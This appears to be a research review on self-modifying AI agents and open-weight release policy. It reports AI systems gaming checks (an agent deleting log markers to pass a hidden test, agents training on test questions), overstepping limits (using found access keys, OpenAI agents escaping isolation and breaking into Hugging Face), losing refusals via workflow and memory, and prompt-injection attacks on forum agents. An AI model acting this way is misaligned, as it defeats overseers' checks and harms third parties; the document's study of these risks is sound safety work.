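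Zhang and colleagues ran a separate 150-round experiment to test whether the system could stop its agents from faking tool use. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code wrote markers into the log. A checking program then searched the model's ordinary text for the same markers. If it found any, the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one. Each agent attempted three programming tasks, and its score was the average over the three. On each task, an agent earned one point for not faking tool use and, only if it earned that point, could earn a second for using tools every time it called the model. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers, and they hid the checking program.

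One line of agents made genuine progress. These agents improved the records of tool use, then tried several repairs, such as deleting a claimed result from the text when no tool had run. The best one, agent 96, scored 1.67 out of 2.

Agent number 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after two edits to the starting agent. The second edit replaced the lines that wrote the markers with a different log format. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the checking program found nothing, even though the model could still fake its tool calls.

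A comment in the new code read "Use structured format instead of text markers", which looks like routine tidying. The edit doesn't show whether the model was working around the check or just producing a neater log, and the selection process would score it the same either way. The agent that disabled the check ranked above the one that had partly fixed the problem. A fixed agent with enough permissions could also tamper with a log, but here the tampering became part of the code that any descendants would inherit. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents defeated the measurement more often when they could see the checking program, which is a good reason to keep a system's tests where it can't access them.

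A loop can also weaken a safeguard without changing any check. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to improve an agent's workflow over 20 rounds, judged only by its success on programming exercises. The workflow grew from a single step into three separate attempts followed by a step that picked or combined the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though nothing about the final workflow looks dangerous.

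The researchers traced this to the selection step, which favoured the more detailed answer. On a request for malicious software, it chose a program that really contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed messages. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, all three will be refusals only about 4.8% of the time ($0.363^3$). A selection step that always picks an answer over a refusal would therefore produce almost exactly the fall they measured. The attempts probably aren't fully independent, but this shows how an ordinary way of improving quality can remove most refusals by accident.

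Memory creates a similar pressure, because agents repeat actions that earned good ratings. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case supplied a record of earlier actions and the feedback they received. With these memories, ten of the 11 models behaved unsafely in 90–100% of customer service cases, up from at most 10% without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved safely in every case, with or without the memories, so the effect is not inevitable.

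The agents in these 40 cases did not build the records themselves, so the results show how models react to a misleading history, but not how often an agent would acquire one. The Shanghai report also shares several researchers with the original misevolution study and uses its method, so it is not fully independent confirmation. Zhao and colleagues are a different group and used memories that the agents had gathered themselves, so their work is better evidence that the problem is general.

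### More capability without new training

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems. The test measures the model in a particular scaffold, and the Gödel machines showed how much a better scaffold can improve a model's performance.

A developer can't allow a fixed margin for this gain, because it varies too much between models. Zhang and colleagues found that the scaffold that roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini only from 23.0% to 33.0%. o3-mini had been four points ahead of Claude with the plain scaffold but was far behind with the evolved one. Someone who tested both models in the plain scaffold and restricted only the better one would have restricted o3-mini, even though Claude became much more capable with the evolved scaffold.

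People often improve the scaffolds of fixed models, so capability can rise after release in both cases, but a self-modifying system can improve its own scaffold without anyone deciding to, and possibly without anyone noticing. Not every edit helps. Liu and colleagues took a scaffold that the Huxley-Gödel Machine had evolved on short exercises and tested it on harder software projects. It solved 13.3% of them, down from 16.7% for the original scaffold. Zhang and colleagues add that newer models need less elaborate scaffolds on current programming benchmarks, which may shrink the gains from self-modification.

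All these experiments measured programming skill. That skill is relevant to cyberattacks, and Liu and colleagues list malicious software among the possible misuses of their system, but none of the scores shows that a self-modifying agent became better at carrying out cyberattacks.

### Which version did it, and who made it?

After an accident with a fixed model, an investigator can usually look up which version was running and which company made it. With a self-modifying system, the investigator also has to find the edit responsible and work out where it came from.

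An archive that records each version's parent, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, makes it easy to trace which versions descend from which. But faults can also spread in ways these records don't show. For example, hybridization in the Mendel Gödel Machine could carry a flawed technique between branches that share none of the relevant code. Gong and colleagues point out that two descendants with the same fault may also have each learned it from the same kind of task, rather than inheriting it from a common ancestor. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs records of what each version learned from and tests of the descendants.

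Changes to weights are harder to trace, because the effect of training may be spread over the whole model. Gong and colleagues also cite research on "subliminal learning", in which a model passes on a trait through training data that never mentions it.

Several people could be responsible for the faulty version, including the model's developer, the scaffold's author, the person running the agent, and whoever wrote the material it learned from. This is the least tested of the five differences. The argument for it is based on how the systems work, because the experiments above did not measure how often investigators would blame the wrong version or person.

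### Agents on a forum

Liu, Yu and colleagues also studied agents that changed themselves in a live setting. They used OpenClaw, a free agent program that runs on the user's computer and can execute commands, edit files and browse the web. Its basic instructions are in the SOUL file, which the agent can rewrite. For 48 hours, the researchers let OpenClaw agents read and interact on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum meant only for AI agents.

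The study used four models: MiniMax-M2.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B. Each agent started with one of three SOUL files, which contained instructions to trust others unconditionally (low safety), make limited checks (medium), or put security first and treat checks as mandatory (high).

The researchers measured how much the agents changed their files and whether the changes made them easier to attack. To attack the agents, they built 30 web pages containing prompt injections, which are instructions planted to take control of an agent that reads them. Twelve pages imitated parts of the OpenClaw platform and hid their instructions from human readers, for example in nearly transparent text. The researchers designed these to make the agent leak data or store a secret phrase in its memory for later use. The other 18 imitated outside sites such as banks, government portals and Slack,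 and used countdown timers and other tricks to make the agent hand over its access key.

How much the agents rewrote themselves depended on the model. Agents running weaker models mostly read posts and left their SOUL files alone, while those running MiniMax-M2.1 made many changes. Agents that started with the high-safety file tended not to change it. The agents stored what they learned in the current conversation, new notes, logs, Python code, the SOUL file and skill files. Someone who monitored only the SOUL file would have missed the rest. This is direct evidence for the tracing problem, at least with this program.

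For the attack test, the researchers gave all four models the SOUL file that MiniMax-M2.1 had rewritten from the medium version.

| Model | Successful attacks, original file | Successful attacks, rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 (53.3%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) |

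Every model became harder to attack, so self-modification does not always make an agent less safe. But the evidence is thin, because two of the models improved by only one attack. More importantly, three of the four were never tested with a file they had rewritten themselves, so the table shows the effect of one good file. The researchers also left out changes to notes, code and skills because these were too hard to reproduce.

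The forum's content probably explains the result. Of its 100 most popular posts, 38 were about safety or attacks, so the agents had in effect spent two days reading security advice. The researchers believe that people had heavily influenced what appeared there. Zhao and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. Memories of finishing tasks made their agents more willing to act. Storing memories of refusing harmful tasks reduced the loss of safety, but also made the agents refuse harmless requests. In both studies, the direction of the change depended on what the agents had been reading or doing, which a developer cannot control once other people are running the system.

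### How small risks add up

An invented example shows why the length of a lineage matters. Its figures are not measurements. Suppose that every accepted edit has a 1% chance of removing a particular safeguard for good. A lineage of 80 edits then loses the safeguard with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 55\%$$

If a check catches nine in ten of the edits that would remove it, the chance per edit falls to 0.1%, and the result becomes

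$$1 - 0.999^{80} \approx 8\%$$

A main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine has 80 rounds, but the system spreads its edits over many branches, so any one agent results from fewer than 80 edits.

This calculation assumes that the edits are independent and equally risky, but real lineages are likely to differ. If half of them never removed the safeguard and the other half removed it in 2% of edits, the average would still be 1% per edit, but only about 40% of lineages would lose the safeguard. The 55% figure would then be too high overall and much too low for the riskier half, of which about 80% would lose it.

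Edits can also affect one another. One edit might loosen the rules for accepting later ones, so that losing one safeguard leads to losing several. The benefit of the check is especially easy to lose, because the system could keep rewording a rejected edit until it passes. A check that catches nine in ten attempts would then only delay the edit, and the risk would climb back towards 55%.

The other assumption is that a lost safeguard is never restored. If each later edit instead has a 10% chance of restoring it, the lineage still has a 55% chance of losing the safeguard at some point, but the chance that the 80th version lacks it is only about 9%.

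Repair is possible in practice, but the simple methods that Shao and colleagues tried were weak. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training for a model that had trained itself raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%. Restoring an earlier version would work much better, if someone noticed the problem and had kept a copy.

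### What self-modification makes easier

In some ways, a system that edits its own code is easier to supervise than one that changes through training, because its edits are text that a person can read, compare with the previous version, and undo. Sakana AI credits the Darwin Gödel Machine's record of changes with exposing the missing markers.

Retraining is much harder to inspect and undo than a change to code. A developer who kept the old weights can return to them, but has no readable list of what the training changed, and removing one bad habit may damage useful abilities. Direct edits to weights fall somewhere in between. When Qwen3.5 27B edited itself, it used code that a person can read, and restoring the old weights would undo the edit exactly. But a person can tell little from the weights about how the model will behave.

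These advantages depend on someone reading the edits. The edit that removed the markers looked harmless, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code too complicated for people to follow. Restoring old code also can't undo a sent email or a data leak.

Self-modification can add safeguards as well as remove them. Agent number 96, for example, modified itself to make fewer false claims. A useful safeguard can be as small as one instruction. Liu, Yu and colleagues hid malicious instructions in online projects and had agents look for code there. Without a warning, the 11 models used the code 82–95% of the time. A reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe cut the rate from 95.0% to 2.7% for Gemini-3-Pro and from 86.2% to 3.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 88.2% to 86.8% for Kimi-K2.

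The researchers wrote that reminder, but an agent could add a similar line to its own instructions. Whether later versions would keep it depends on how they are scored. If the score counts only finished tasks, a reminder that makes the agent more cautious is a disadvantage. Gong and colleagues therefore want security checks to be part of how a system selects its edits. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring designs with a component that the agent cannot modify and that can halt the rest of the system.

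People contributed to all of these successes, through the score, the instructions or the forum posts. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, it is still an open question whether a self-modifying system can preserve a safeguard from one version to the next without human input.

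## What is the case for stricter rules on open release?

Self-modification can remove safeguards or add them, so somebody has to notice which has happened and respond. The main argument for stricter rules is that, once people have downloaded a system, nobody may be able to do this. It runs as follows:

1. Tests before release cover only the version tested.
2. A self-modifying system leaves that version behind.
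3. A developer that runs the system itself can retest, patch or withdraw it.
4. Nobody can do this for downloaded copies.

Therefore open release costs more safety for a self-modifying system than for a fixed one. If $R$ is the risk a system poses, and "hosted" means that the developer runs it on its own computers, the conclusion is

$$R^{\text{self-modifying}}_{\text{open}} - R^{\text{self-modifying}}_{\text{hosted}} \;>\; R^{\text{fixed}}_{\text{open}} - R^{\text{fixed}}_{\text{hosted}}$$

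A self-modifying system could be riskier than a fixed one by the same amount whether it is hosted or openly released. That would be a reason for stricter rules on all self-modifying systems, but not for special rules about openness.

An invented example shows how self-modification could strengthen the case for stricter rules. Suppose a host removes any serious fault after one month, while faults in downloaded copies are permanent. A fixed model has a 10% chance of a hidden fault at release. Over a year, users can expect 0.1 months of exposure to a fault if the model is hosted and 1.2 months if it is open, so open release adds 1.1 months. A self-modifying system has the same 10% chance at release, plus a 5% chance of picking up a new fault at the start of each month. Counting each fault separately, its expected exposure is 0.7 months if hosted and 5.1 if open. Open release therefore adds 4.4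 months, four times as much as for the fixed model.

This depends heavily on the assumption that nobody repairs downloaded copies. If users removed faults as quickly as a host would, releasing either system openly would cause no extra harm.

### Do safety tests go out of date?

Tests of one version can be a poor guide to the next, even when a developer makes the changes. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks. Across 40 comparisons, scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, against about 2.2 points expected from chance under a simple statistical model. The newer model did worse in 47.5% of the comparisons. A new generation is usually a much bigger change than a self-edit, so the 8-point figure doesn't apply to self-modifying systems. But the results are a good reason not to assume a later version is at least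 as safe as the one before.

Hosted models also change, sometimes without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check of several Claude models, in which a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests the service may have changed without notice, but models can give different answers to the same request, so a single failure is weak evidence of a change. Still, someone who downloads a fixed model can keep the version they tested, which a customer of a hosted model often can't. So for fixed models, the point about outdated tests partly favours open release.

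Tests may not reliably predict how even the tested version will behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This makes the ability to act after release more valuable for both self-modifying and fixed systems, and it narrows the difference between them. In the example above, if the chance of a hidden fault at release were 30% instead of 10%, the expected loss from opening the self-modifying system would be twice that from opening the fixed one, instead of four times.

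Self-modifying systems vary widely in how far they move from their tested versions. The coding agent that stored its own strategies lost nearly half of its refusals in three rounds. Shao and colleagues also found that models training on their own data became less safe even when the data contained nothing explicitly unsafe, so screening the data for harmful material would not have prevented the decline. *Hyperagents* (2026) presents a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also edit its own method of improvement. It predicts that more capable systems of this kind could change faster than people can audit them. The researchers ran theirs in a sandbox and published logs of its code changes.

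At the other extreme, the model in *Recursive Self-Editing* made four edits to its own weights over five rounds, and its accuracy on a separate set of maths problems rose only from 76.30% to 77.75%. A test of its mathematical ability from before the edits would still be a good guide. Every self-modifying system comes to differ in some way from the version that was tested, but this matters for safety only if the changes affect its safeguards or dangerous abilities.

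### Who can fix a downloaded copy?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show that a developer has more control over a model it hosts than over one whose weights it has released. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Later that year it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than three million times a month. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could not have recalled it.

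A host's control has limits too. OpenAI acted only after the faulty version had reached the public. When a customer connects a hosted model to their own scaffold, the host can block requests but can't inspect or restore the notes and code that the agent edits on the customer's computer. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both hosted models, became more willing to carry out harmful requests when Zhao and colleagues gave them memories of harmless tasks. A developer can fully retest and repair a self-modifying system only if it also runs the scaffold and memory.

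With open weights, the developer loses even partial control. Casper and colleagues point out that a user can switch off any filter outside the model. Safeguards trained into the weights last longer, but enough fine-tuning can undo any of them, so technical protections can only make tampering take more work. Thousands of open text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation, and modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

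The developer also can't check who its users are or enforce its terms of use. Open models are often modified and redistributed several times, sometimes across borders. Anyone who modifies a model can introduce a harmful behaviour, and it may be hard to find out later who did.

Fixed open models already have all of these problems. Self-modification makes some of them worse, though it doesn't make a download any more permanent. A safeguard can disappear without anyone trying to remove it, and the chain of modified versions can include some that no person wrote. Tse and colleagues advise assessing the range of possible variants before release, which is harder when copies of the same release can develop in different directions.

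The person running a downloaded copy can still retest and repair it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that operators test each new skill in a sandbox, have a person approve it, and keep every version so they can undo changes. It also recommends reviewing recent additions if performance drops, and advises against letting systems in everyday use change their own weights. A careful hospital or bank could follow this advice with an open model, and might notice problems that a distant developer would miss.

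Nobody can make every user of an openly released system take precautions. Liu and colleagues tested the Mendel Gödel Machine's agents in containers without network access, and write that any use beyond this setting requires a fresh review. They warn that without one, unintended changes could spread in ways that are hard to audit or reverse. They did not carry out dedicated safety audits of the evolved agents, and they cannot ensure that people who download the system will.

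The argument still holds under the weaker but more accurate premise that nobody can retest or withdraw all the downloaded copies. If half the users in the example removed faults as promptly as a host and the other half never did, opening the self-modifying system would add 2.2 months of exposure and opening the fixed one would add 0.55. Both increases are half what they were, but the self-modifying system's is still four times the fixed one's.

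### Can't people already modify any open model?

The most serious objection to the argument for stricter rules is that any open-weight model can differ from the version that was tested as soon as someone fine-tunes it. The difficulties that Casper and colleagues describe arose with ordinary open models. If the argument applies to all open-weight models, it supports caution about capable open models in general rather than a separate rule for self-modifying ones.

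The objection is especially strong for deliberate misuse, because an attacker has little need for a model that modifies itself. According to Tse and colleagues, an attacker can undo safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and can get the model itself to write them. Most users don't need to know how to do this, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download.

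Supporters of a separate rule can reply that changing a fixed model takes skill, money and a human decision each time, while a self-modifying system may need none of these once someone starts it. The evidence for this differs greatly between skill, money and human decisions.

AI agents are rapidly reducing the skill needed to post-train an open model, which means turning a raw model into a useful one. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours and one processor to do this. The best score rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months, according to the researchers' figures quoted in the March newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026), while the official versions made by the models' developers scored 51.1%. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, June 2026) showed that agents also benefit from written guidance. A ready-made set of workflows and rules raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on the same benchmark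 from 12.13 to 19.58.

By October, agents had matched a developer's official version of a model. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a small raw model from Alibaba, along with computing power, starter code and public data, but no research advice. After 104 hours, the agents' version scored 67.3 on six tasks, compared with 66.5 for Alibaba's own. It also scored slightly higher, 48.2 to 47.9, on a second set of tests the agents did not know about. The agents used about 3,300 processor-hours, while *PostTrainBench* allows ten, so this does not show that they could match the official version on the smaller budget.

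| Experiment | What made the changes | What it changed | Resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PostTrainBench* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Small open models | 10 hours on one processor | 23.2%, against 51.1% for official versions |
| *Athanor* | Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | A 4-billion-parameter open model | 104 hours on 32 processors, about $12,000 in all | 67.3, against 66.5 for the official version |
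| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3.5 27B | Its own weights | A few hours on one processor | 57.2% to 63.8% in the best session |
| *Recursive Self-Editing* | Qwen3.8-27B | Its own weights, four times | Eight processors | 76.30% to 77.75% |

The scores come from different tests, so they can't be compared between rows. Only the last two rows involve self-modification. In the first two, closed models improved a separate open model. Someone who lacks the skill to alter a fixed open model can therefore use an agent to do it, which supports the objection more than the reply.

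Self-modification still removes one obstacle. A company hosting an agent could refuse the job or close the customer's account, but nobody can do this when a downloaded model edits itself. So far, however, open models that edit themselves have achieved much less than the hosted agents, and their edits may not even be better than crude alternatives. In *Self-WSP*, random changes to a very small model's weights did as well as the model's own edits on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but did worse on the harder MATH-500.

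The reply is weakest on cost. Removing safeguards was already cheap. Making a model more capable costs more, but the price depends mainly on the model's size and the amount of computing, not on who designs the changes. Fan and colleagues needed only one graphics processor for a model with 27 billion parameters. Tse and colleagues expect that only well-resourced groups will have the computing power and expertise to seriously modify the largest open models. If such a model could edit itself, it would replace some of that expertise, but the operator would still have to pay for the computers.

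The reply is much stronger on human decisions. People who remove a model's safeguards normally mean to, but the agents that lost theirs by storing memories or improving their workflows were doing ordinary work, and nobody had asked them to become less safe. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards from an open model. These users avoid the usual kinds of tampering unless they download a version that someone else has altered. A self-modifying agent, however, could lose similar safeguards just by doing everyday work for them.

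Agents also make choices that a person supervising each step might stop. In *PostTrainBench*, some agents trained the model on the test questions, and others used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. The *Athanor* agents were good at spotting badly formatted or overlong training data, but rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct.

Ordinary fine-tuning can cause accidents too. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safeguards. But a person has to start each round of fine-tuning, so they have an obvious time to test the result. An agent that saves new memories all day has no such time unless its designers add one. *Recursive Self-Editing* partly addresses this by storing every accepted edit as a program that a person can audit or undo, and by checking the edit on problems the model can't see.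 That check measures only mathematical accuracy, however, and no person has to approve the edit.

The objection therefore defeats much of the original argument, because people who want a dangerous open model can already make one, and self-modification currently gives them little extra help. A narrower argument about accidents remains. Ordinary users may end up with less safe systems without choosing to, and nobody can find and repair all of them. There is good laboratory evidence for such losses of safety, but there are no comparable figures for downloaded systems in everyday use. Those figures would be hard to collect because nobody can monitor the copies.

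Stricter rules would be harder to justify on the grounds that systems might escape human control. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they assess because they know of no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They would add it if such evidence appeared.

### Would openness speed up a race?

Open release may also make competition between developers closer. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if developers promptly published their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, they would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be close to the lead.

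A developer in a close race risks losing its lead if it pauses for safety work. Bostrom imagines a safety method that takes six months to build and test, and that developers can add only once the rest of a system is finished. A developer with a long lead could accept the delay, but one with rivals close behind would probably lose the lead, perhaps to a less careful one. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safety work. Close competition also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

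Bostrom thinks openness might speed up AI development, leaving less time for safety research. Safety researchers would gain less from openness than other AI researchers, because they already tend to share their work. But he expects the overall effect on speed to be modest, and is more concerned that a leading developer would lose the ability to pause.

He also sees benefits in openness. Outsiders can correct a developer's wishful thinking, and they may care more about the public good than the developer does. He considers wishful thinking more likely about safety than about capability, because developers get more objective feedback on what a system can do. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself, and developers who expect to share in those benefits even if a competitor wins have less reason to cut corners on safety.

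Ideas published long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread by then anyway, so publishing them early does less harm. A developer could share its work at first and stop later, but then rivals would have little reason to trust its promise to share. Bostrom tentatively supports openness about safety methods and goals, but worries that openness about code and science would make advanced AI harder to control.

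Bostrom wrote about AI development in general, before today's language models, and his argument doesn't single out self-modifying systems. It would support a separate rule only if publishing a self-modifying system helped rivals more than publishing an equally capable fixed model. That is plausible for a system that improves itself well. Either release helps rivals reach a certain level, but a working method of improvement could also help them keep up afterwards.

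But the same concern applies to published tools that automate research on other models. Athanor is one such open system, and Zhou and colleagues hope others will use it to scale up autonomous AI research. Its agents trained a separate model and did not modify themselves. The race argument is therefore a reason to look closely at tools for automated AI research, whether or not they modify themselves, but not a reason to restrict an assistant that edits its own notes.

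### Does self-modification make small risks add up faster?

Bengio and colleagues warn that small marginal risks can add up to a large total. This can happen because of the baseline developers use to measure marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models released so far. The paper found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

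Suppose that each developer compares its model with everything already available. Let $R_0$ be the risk before the first release and $R_i$ the risk just after release $i$. The marginal risks of $n$ releases then add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - R_{i-1}) = R_n - R_0$$

A limit on each release does not limit the total increase, $R_n - R_0$, which can keep growing as long as developers keep releasing models. Measuring against the older baseline shows this total directly.

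Competition can make this worse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. One release with weak protections could therefore lead to others. The effect lasts longer with open releases, because a company can withdraw a hosted model but not copies that people have downloaded.

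The equation assumes that nothing changes between releases. Suppose instead that release $i$ adds a marginal risk $m_i$ on the day it comes out, and that the systems already in use add a further $d_i$ before the next release. The total increase is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

Developers assess only $m_i$, the risk each release adds at first. When the next developer assesses a release, the extra risk $d_i$ from later changes to the previous one is already part of the baseline, so no developer counts it. Suppose ten releases each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, and later changes to each add another half a point. The total is 15 points, but the developers' assessments include only ten.

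Fixed open models also contribute to this unrecorded risk, because people fine-tune them and build better scaffolds for them. Self-modification could add to the risk, because systems could change without anyone having to modify them. It could also reduce the risk if the changes made systems safer, as happened with some agents on the Moltbook forum. Nobody has measured either effect.

Improvements would accumulate much faster if each one made the next larger or quicker. Experiments with open models have not shown this. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, the five rounds raised accuracy on the problems used to choose the edits by 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points. These figures are probably too high, because the software kept the best of up to eight candidates each round, and some of those would have done well by luck. On problems not used to choose the edits, the total gain was 1.45 points, or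 about seven more correct answers per 500.

The very small model in *Self-WSP* did better in its best runs, reaching more than four times its original score on MATH-500, but typical runs made little further progress. The *Athanor* agents' gains also levelled off. Within an hour, all four were working from the same public collection of worked solutions, and they tried few alternatives afterwards. All these experiments measured useful abilities, which may not grow at the same rate as risk. The clearest sign of acceleration is still METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic does not publish its models' weights.

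## What is the case for releasing self-modifying systems openly?

Supporters of open release object to leaving self-improvement to companies that keep their models private. They argue that outsiders need copies of capable systems to study them, defend against attackers, share in the gains, and be sure they can keep using the same system. They also argue that most people who download a system lack the computing power to start runaway self-improvement with it. People usually make these arguments about open-weight models in general, so each needs further reasoning to show that it applies to self-modifying systems.

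### Outsiders need a copy to check the science

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) briefly argue for openness on scientific grounds, because knowledge advances when researchers publish results that others can reproduce and build on. They work at Meta's research laboratory FAIR and observe that several industrial laboratories are moving away from open AI research. They agree with an earlier report on malicious uses of AI that companies shouldn't use fear of misuse to justify more secrecy than the risk requires, for instance when their real motive is competition.

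They only partly support the case for releasing self-modifying systems, though. They mainly argue against autonomous self-improvement as a goal, which they call "fraught with danger". They prefer "co-improvement", in which people and AI systems do AI research together at every stage, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors. They also accept "managed openness" where society needs it to prevent harm, and want researchers to keep discussing the limits as capabilities rise. Their passage on openness is about publishing science, which doesn't always require publishing weights.

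Experiments on small open models give better evidence that outsiders need the weights. After the MIT team published the edits that GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, had made to Qwen3.5-0.8B, *Self-WSP* tested the same edits on a separate copy. The stronger edit raised the model's score on MATH-500 to 49.5%, close to the 48.1% that the MIT team had reported. The simpler edit, which set 256 columns of one matrix to zero, reached only 13.8%. *Self-WSP* also tried 352 random edits, and the one selected as best reached 14.0%, so the simpler edit did no better than a random search.

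They also tested whether the small model understood the edits it made to itself. When they listed its editable parts in order, 62% of its valid edits fell in the first layer. When they shuffled the list, only 2.9% did, so the model had mostly been editing whatever came first. Its full explanation for one edit was "The cost of one chair is \$11", copied from an answer to a maths problem. In another test, the original model proposed all the edits, but they changed only the copy that solved the problems. On GSM8K, this worked about as well on average as letting the editor edit itself, so self-editing brought no clear benefit. Nobody could run these tests on a model available only through an API.

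A self-modifying scaffold is also easier to reproduce when it runs on an open model. Liu and colleagues published the Mendel Gödel Machine's code and ran it with a Qwen model that anyone can download. Repeating the main Darwin Gödel Machine run exactly would require Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic can withdraw.

The usual reply is that some outsiders can study a system without everyone having a copy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments consider requiring independent evaluators to test AI systems before companies use them internally, or placing evaluators inside certain companies. The paper, whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, compares the idea to existing supervision of nuclear plants and banks. METR's work at Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of this approach,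 since METR saw internal data but other researchers can't check the redacted evidence.

The scientific argument for open release is strongest for small systems. Many groups can afford to run them, and a 0.8-billion-parameter model that edits itself badly is unlikely to hurt anyone. The most capable systems could do more harm, and fewer researchers could afford to repeat the experiments, so giving evaluators privileged access is a better substitute for open release than it is with small systems.

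### Defenders need comparable tools

In July 2026, technology companies feared that the US government would restrict open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software and could profit from wider use of open models, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond the letter.

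A good example came eight days earlier. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a system of autonomous AI agents used a malicious dataset to break into part of the company's infrastructure. The agents collected login credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. They left a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log through the APIs of leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.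 It also avoided sending the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, to another company.

The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own agents. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI had assigned roughly 1,200 internal agents to hacking tests, each meant to be isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face to get private information. OpenAI (2026) stated that no model planned for upcoming release took part in the break-in. A rule against open release would not have stopped this attack, and it might have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to investigate.

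This is strong evidence that a company should have a capable open model ready before an attack, but much weaker evidence for releasing self-modifying systems, because nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that GLM-5.2 changed itself during the investigation. Closed providers could also fix part of the problem by giving vetted investigators access with fewer filters, though investigators would still have to send the providers sensitive data. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

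Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter on 27 July. He wrote that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thought wide access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. In biology, he wrote, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

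Amodei wants governments to require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to exempt less capable ones. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). He said testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's participation. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from limits on open ones, but the tests would also apply to its own models.

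Both sides can be right, in different fields. Chan and colleagues point out that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, AI could speed up both attack and defence. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. The Hugging Face case supports the letter on cybersecurity but isn't relevant to Amodei's example.

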